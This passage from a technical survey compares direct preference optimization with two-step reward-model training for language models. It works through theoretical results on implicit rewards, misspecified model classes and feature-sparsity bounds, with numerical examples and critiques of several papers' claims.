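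They also explain why the reward and the policy can differ in complexity when each determines the other. Suppose the task is to write four digits that add up to 18, and the best policy writes every such string equally often. Judging a string only requires adding its digits. Writing one is harder, because even to choose the first digit with the right probability, the policy has to count the ways of finishing the string after each choice. Of the 670 valid strings, 75 begin with a 4 and 55 begin with a 0, so the policy should start with 4 about 11.2% of the time and with 0 about 8.2%.

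The general form of this count is the policy's soft Q-function,

$$Q(x, y_{\le t}) = \log \sum_{\text{completions}} e^{r(x,y)},$$

where the sum runs over all the answers that begin with the tokens so far. The policy's score for each possible next token, before the network converts the scores into probabilities, equals this quantity up to a constant. A DPO-trained network has to learn these values from the labels. A global reward model learns only $r$, and the second step does the counting, or approximates it by sampling.

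In the digits example, a policy that always wrote 9900 would be correct every time and very easy to learn. The entropy bonus and the KL penalty both discourage this lack of variety, so the complexity of writing depends on the training objective as well as the task.

The reward's simplicity is so far an inference from how the policies perform. Swamy and colleagues have not measured the complexity of either function in a trained network, but they suggest that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside such networks, might make this possible.

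### A competing explanation

In their study of implicit rewards, Razin and colleagues also challenge a closely related idea, which is that these rewards rank answers badly because the network must also learn to write good ones. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one while the policy's probability of writing a correct answer satisfies

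$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x)\; e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is 7.4. If the reference policy finds a correct answer once in a million attempts, the trained policy can judge answers perfectly and still produce a correct one fewer than eight times in a million.

One experiment tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one can be extremely hard. A trained Pythia model with 1 billion parameters distinguished valid routes from invalid ones in new networks with 99.3% accuracy as an implicit reward model and 98.0% as an explicit one. When the implicit reward model was used to generate routes, it produced no valid ones.

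This weakens the argument that DPO's implicit reward must rank poorly because it encodes a policy. It doesn't refute the claim that two-step training finds better policies, since the DPO-trained model in this experiment could rank routes but not generate valid ones. A two-step method might not have done better, however, because if the policy never samples a valid route, the reward model has none to score highly.

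Razin and colleagues proposed that implicit rewards depend too heavily on particular tokens. To test this, they trained models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing, then tested the models on paraphrases. Explicit rewards ranked every pair correctly, while implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly. This is far worse than guessing, so training had made implicit rewards favour disagreement when the wording changed.

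Both accounts predict that a separate reward model will usually rank a policy's new summaries better than DPO's implicit reward does. The token account also explains why implicit rewards do about as well as explicit ones when only the subject changes, which Swamy and colleagues' account does not obviously predict. The two-word test, however, favors Swamy and colleagues' account. Razin and colleagues prove that, with fixed internal representations, an implicit reward trained on one-token answers learns nothing about unseen tokens, while an explicit reward can generalize to them. A separate reward model should therefore have been especially useful for very short summaries, but it helped very little. This comparison is indirect because one group measured rankings and the other measured policies. Both mechanisms could also operate at once.

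### How far the result extends

Training on new pairs has helped in other experiments too. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which iterative DPO did much better than ordinary DPO. Those studies support the pattern, but they don't show that simple rewards cause it. Zhang and colleagues' DP3O provides more specific support, since it closed half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO by fitting an explicit preference model, without using any new answers.

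The evidence for the hypothesis comes from one task, writing short summaries of Reddit posts, and one family of fairly small models. Swamy and colleagues describe the hypothesis as the explanation with the least evidence against it. They predict that the two-step method's lead will grow on tasks that need longer planning, such as conversations with many turns, software agents and robotics. The offline robot experiments with DPPO and IPL can't settle that prediction, because their agents learned from fixed recordings and could not try new behaviour for the reward model to score.

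## When the reward or policy model cannot fit the truth

The theorems under which two-step training and DPO reach the same policy assume that the networks can represent the functions they have to learn. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when the networks can't. For example, OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion, so the reward model was much more limited than the policy. The policy can also be the more limited model, because the function it has to represent may be harder.

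Shi and colleagues judge both methods by the value of the final policy, which is its average true reward $r^*$ minus the usual KL penalty. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model under $r^*$, so the assumed model of human choice is correct. Raters supply unlimited labels comparing answers drawn from the reference policy, and every training step finds the exact optimum. A model class is the set of functions an architecture can represent by varying its weights. The outcome depends on whether the reward class contains $r^*$ and whether the policy class contains $\pi^*$, the policy with the highest possible value.

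| | Reward class contains $r^*$ | Reward class is too small |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains $\pi^*$ | Both methods find $\pi^*$ | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy class is too small | Two-step is at least as good | Either can win |

Most of this table follows from the definitions. If the reward class contains $r^*$, unlimited labels recover it up to a constant, and the second step then picks the best policy in the policy class. No other method limited to the same policies can do better. If the policy class contains $\pi^*$, DPO finds it, and no policy has a higher value. Showing that the losing method can be strictly worse requires examples.

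### Three answers and one constraint

Suppose answers A and B each earn a true reward of 1 and answer C earns 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta = 0.1$. The optimal policy produces A and B about half the time each and C about 0.002% of the time. Its value is 0.959.

To make the policy class too small, Shi and colleagues describe each answer by a list of features, place C's features exactly halfway between A's and B's, and let the policy's log-probabilities depend linearly on the features. Every policy in the class must then satisfy

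$$\pi(C) = \sqrt{\pi(A)\,\pi(B)}.$$

Such a policy can make C rare only by making A or B rare too.

The two-step method learns the true reward and then writes one of the good answers, say A, more than 99.9% of the time. Its value is 0.890, below 0.959 because of the KL penalty for almost never writing B.

DPO has to fit the comparisons instead. Raters prefer A to C and B to C 73% of the time each, and they split evenly between A and B. Under the constraint, raising A's implicit reward above C's pushes B's below C's by the same amount, so improving the fit to one comparison worsens the fit to the other by more. The loss is lowest when all three implicit rewards are equal. DPO therefore stays at the reference policy, with a value of 0.667, and changing $\beta$ or collecting more labels makes no difference.

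The DPO loss gives the comparison of B with C the same weight as the comparison of A with C, even though errors in comparing B with C don't matter if the policy never writes B. Reinforcement learning instead weights each answer by how often the policy writes it.

Shi and colleagues show that fresh labels on the policy's own answers can also fail to fix the problem. In a version of the example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, they limit how far the policy can favour A over B or B over A. They then run online DPO with PILAF, a sampling scheme designed to make online DPO follow the true value closely. This run also ends at the reference policy, with a value of 8.0, while the two-step method reaches 9.9.

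The second counterexample moves the constraint from the policy to the reward model. The policy can now take any form, but the reward model must score C halfway between A and B. By the same arithmetic as before, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward. Reinforcement learning therefore stays at the reference policy, and the value is 0.667. DPO fits the comparisons exactly and finds the optimal policy.

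| Model with the constraint | Two-step | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Policy | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| Reward model | 0.667 | 0.959 |
| Both | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Shi and colleagues prove that the methods perform equally well whenever the reward model and DPO's implicit reward can express the same scores, even if those scores fit the true reward badly.

### When both models are too small in different ways

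If the reward and policy model classes differ and neither can fit the truth, a reward model that fits the labels poorly can lead to the better policy. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the policy has the constraint above, and the reward model can only assign scores of 0.1 to A, 0 to C and −0.1 to B. It wrongly ranks C above B and fits the labels worse than equal scores would. But the policy trained on it writes A 67% of the time, C 24% and B 9%, for a value of 0.729, while DPO's value remains 0.667. The faulty reward model leads to a better policy because it happens to break the tie between A and B, which a constrained policy needs to do.

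In another example, the reward class is larger than the set of implicit rewards, and the two-step method does worse. The reward model overestimates the gap between good and bad answers, and the policy moves too far from the reference. The difference in value is about 0.000005, so the example proves that a loss is possible but doesn't suggest that it matters.

Shi and colleagues also ask what a reward model should minimize if the only goal is a good policy. When the policy class can express the optimal policy for any reward in the reward class, improving the value amounts to reducing

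$$\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_r}\Big[\big(r^*(y) - r^*(y')\big) - \big(r(y) - r(y')\big)\Big]^2,$$

where $\pi_r$ is the policy that the learned reward $r$ would produce. The reward gaps need to be right for the answers that the trained policy will write. Ordinary fitting makes them right, as far as the class allows, for the answers in the labelled pairs. With an adequate reward class and unlimited labels the distinction disappears, since one function fits both sets of answers. With an inadequate one, the labels determine where the errors go.

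Fresh labels can help in that situation. In an example with rewards of 24, 12 and 0, where the same constraint applies to the reward model and the policy, the two-step method and ordinary DPO both reach a value of 15.6, while online DPO reaches 20.3. A two-step method could refit its reward model to fresh labels too, so the gain comes from which responses are labeled and is not evidence against using a reward model.

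### Few labels and few features that matter

With limited data, a model can do badly even if its class contains the right function. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward is much easier to estimate than the policy, although both models use the same number of features and both classes contain the right function.

The policy writes two tokens, $a$ and then $b$. The first token has $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect its own contribution to the reward. The second token's contribution is a single feature of the pair,

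$$\psi_1(a,b) = \psi_1(b) + w^\top \psi(a),$$

where the weights $w$ involve nearly all the features of $a$. A reward model reads the finished pair, so this feature is already part of its input. For the first token, it has to learn only $k$ weights that differ from zero.

The policy can't make use of the same feature. After a given first token, $w^\top\psi(a)$ is the same for every possible second token. The probabilities of the second tokens have to add up to 1, so a bonus that they all share cancels out. If every continuation of $a$ earns two extra points, no continuation becomes more likely than another, and the only way to collect the bonus is to write $a$ more often. The policy's weights for the first token therefore have to be

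$$\theta_{\text{policy}} = \theta_{\text{reward}} + w.$$

Adding $w$ turns a list with $k$ nonzero entries into one with about $d$. This is a small case of the soft Q-function from the digits example.

Shi and colleagues measure error as the average squared mistake in the reward gap over the labelled pairs. With $n$ labels, the bound for DPO is of order $d/n$, and the bound for a reward model that exploits the sparsity is of order $k \log d/n$. If we ignore constants, the bounds for $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 5$ and $n = 10{,}000$ are 0.1 and about 0.0035, a 29-fold difference.

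The lower figure requires a search for the best-fitting weights with at most $k$ nonzero entries. Choosing 5 features out of 1,000 allows about 8 trillion combinations, and a real system could not try them all. The practical alternative is to add a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, which pushes most of them to zero. Its bound is the square root of the other one,

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}} \approx 0.059,$$

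less than a factor of two below DPO's. It also shrinks more slowly as labels accumulate. Beyond about 29,000 labels, DPO has the lower bound.

At 10,000 labels, 0.1 is only an upper limit on DPO's error. Shi and colleagues prove that no estimator of the DPO policy can have a worst-case error below order $d/n$, but their proof requires on the order of $d^2 \log d$ labels, or about 7 million here. With that many labels, the practical estimator's bound is about 15 times as high as DPO's, although its actual error may be much lower. The separation is therefore proven only for the estimator that requires the infeasible search.

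The separation also depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Yunzhen Yao and others that a reward model built on frozen features can be effective using 4.2–7.5% of them, compared with 0.5% in the example above. For a model with 4,096 features, these higher shares reduce the ratio between the two bounds to 1.6–2.9, even with the exhaustive search.

To make the proof work, the task also gives both learners the correct weights for the second token in advance and has raters compare only answers that repeat one token twice. The theorems do not directly extend to answers of three or more tokens, but Shi and colleagues argue that the underlying reason does, because a policy always has to combine the reward with the value of what might follow. The separation vanishes if the policy chooses a whole answer in a single step and its score is linear in the same features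 as the reward, because the two methods then have the same weights to learn.

### Tests with a small language model

Shi and colleagues checked these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using questions from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. A separate model that scores harmlessness supplied the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They ran each experiment three times.

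The results matched the table of four cases. The two-step method did better than online DPO with the true reward and a weakened policy, but worse with a weakened reward model and a full policy. It also did worse when both were weakened, which Shi and colleagues attributed to a reward model that was too weak. When neither was weakened, they multiplied the true reward by 0.4, 1 and 4, and the two-step method gained a clear advantage as the rewards grew. Their theory predicts this, because online DPO's loss approximates the true value less closely when reward gaps are large.

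However, the comparisons changed more than just the model classes. Shi and colleagues used the scoring model itself as the strong reward model, so the two-step method did not have to learn a reward from labels. The weak reward model learned from the dataset's safety labels, while under their definition, online DPO receives the true preferences on new answers. If the experiment followed that definition, online DPO had both better information and a better model in the second test.

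In a separate experiment, they fitted DPO's implicit reward and an explicit reward model to between 1,000 and 9,000 labels, on overall quality and on safety. The explicit reward model did better than the implicit one as the number of labels fell. This agrees with the theory but does not show that sparsity is the cause, because Razin and colleagues' token-based explanation also predicts an advantage for explicit rewards.

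Shi and colleagues also try to sort earlier studies into their four cases, and one of these classifications seems wrong. They attribute DPO's win over PPO in the 2023 film-review test to a weak reward model. But DPO also beat a version of PPO trained on the true reward, which could not happen in any of the four cases if optimization were exact.

### Counting features

An earlier comparison did not involve sparsity. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ known features and that the policy's log-probabilities depend linearly on $d_P$ features. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. The policy's features must also be able to express any reward in the reward class, which leaves little room for a policy simpler than the reward. Nika and colleagues measure how much true reward the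 final policy gives up, without subtracting a KL penalty. Apart from a term that the penalty causes in both methods, the bounds are of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \;\;\text{for the two-step method and}\;\; \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \;\;\text{for DPO}.$$

With 1,000 features in each model, 10,000 labels and $\beta = 0.1$, the two bounds are 0.32 and 1.0, the second being DPO's. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1.0 guarantees nothing. DPO's bound falls faster as labels are added, however, and it equals the other at 100,000 labels and is lower beyond that.

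The comparison changes again if the developer can tune $\beta$. Setting it to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ turns DPO's bound into $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which differs from the two-step bound only in the number of features. With 10,000 labels, a reward with 100 features would then give a two-step bound of 0.1, and a policy with 1,000 features would give a DPO bound of 0.32. The two-step method can also set $\beta$ to zero in this theory, which removes the error caused by the penalty, whereas DPO's bound grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks.

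Nika and colleagues also consider a reward class too small to contain the true reward. If the best available reward is off by at most $\epsilon$, the two-step bound gains a $2\epsilon$ term that more labels cannot remove. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the policy could permanently lose 0.1 in true reward. DPO can shrink its corresponding term by lowering $\beta$ as labels accumulate, provided its policy class is adequate. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' result for a weak reward model.

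In Nika and colleagues' analysis, the two-step method has an advantage mainly when the reward has fewer features than the policy. Shi and colleagues' task shows that equal feature counts don't guarantee equal performance, because the policy may need all of its features while the reward needs only a few.

Nika and colleagues also drop the assumption of exact optimization and bound how fast gradient descent converges to each solution. With 10,000 labels, the error bound halves about every 6,900 steps for fitting the reward and about every 69,000 steps for DPO with $\beta = 0.1$.

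### Guarantees without a reward model

A method can have a guarantee without inferring a reward. Zhang, Wei and Ying described an algorithm in 2024 that finds the best policy from comparisons alone. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) proves a result for language models by assuming that preferences depend directly on the probabilities of an ideal model $\pi^*$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)^\gamma}{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)^\gamma + \pi^*(y_2 \mid x)^\gamma}.$$

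If $\gamma = 0.5$ and the ideal model is four times as likely to write one answer as another, raters choose the likelier answer two thirds of the time. Fitting a policy to the labels by maximum likelihood then brings it close to the ideal model, with an error of order

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{C}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\log |\Pi|}{n}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, which must be finite and contain $\pi^*$. The coefficient $C$ is large if the labelled answers give little information about the answers the ideal model would write.

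The same paper proves a $1/n$ rate for a method that resembles standard RLHF, with a reward model and a reinforcement-learning step. It describes this guarantee as superior and as the first theoretical confirmation that RLHF outperforms DPO. That claim is too strong because both results are upper bounds, and a lower upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error.

The number of labels needed can depend mainly on coverage, the quantity behind $C$. Suppose a robot's new policy is twice as likely as the recorded one to take each of 50 actions. It is then $2^{50}$, or about a million billion, times as likely to produce the whole sequence, so a bound that depends on this ratio would be useless. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that the number of labels DPO needs depends instead on the ratio for single state-action pairs. If the robot's earlier actions don't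 affect which states it reaches, that ratio is only 2.

The improvement does little for language models. Their state is all the text written so far, so the last state and action already identify the whole answer, and the two ratios are equal.

### From the theorems to neural networks

The feature counts in these bounds have no exact counterpart in a large network. Liu and colleagues list final representations that range from 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 in GPT-3. If a developer froze the network and trained only the output layer, $d_R$ would equal the length of this representation, and fitting the reward would be an ordinary logistic regression. Training usually adjusts the whole network, so the relevant count might be much larger than 12,288, or smaller if the adjustments lie in only a few directions.

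Bounds that depend on the number of policies are worse. A network with 7 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, can represent up to $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ policies, so $\log|\Pi|$ could be as high as 78 billion. The guarantee in *Beyond RLHF* would need more than 78 billion labels to give a useful bound for such a network, even with perfect coverage. In practice far fewer labels are enough because training tends to find simple functions, which counting policies does not take into account.

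The four cases don't depend on linear features or on counting, so they apply unchanged to neural networks. But they require exact optimization, and PPO can fall well short of it, as Xu and colleagues' tuning experiments showed. That shortfall could hide or reverse an advantage that comes from the model classes. Developers also can't check directly which case applies, because nobody knows the raters' true reward. Poor accuracy on held-out labels might mean that the reward class is too small, but inconsistent raters or too few labels would also lower accuracy.
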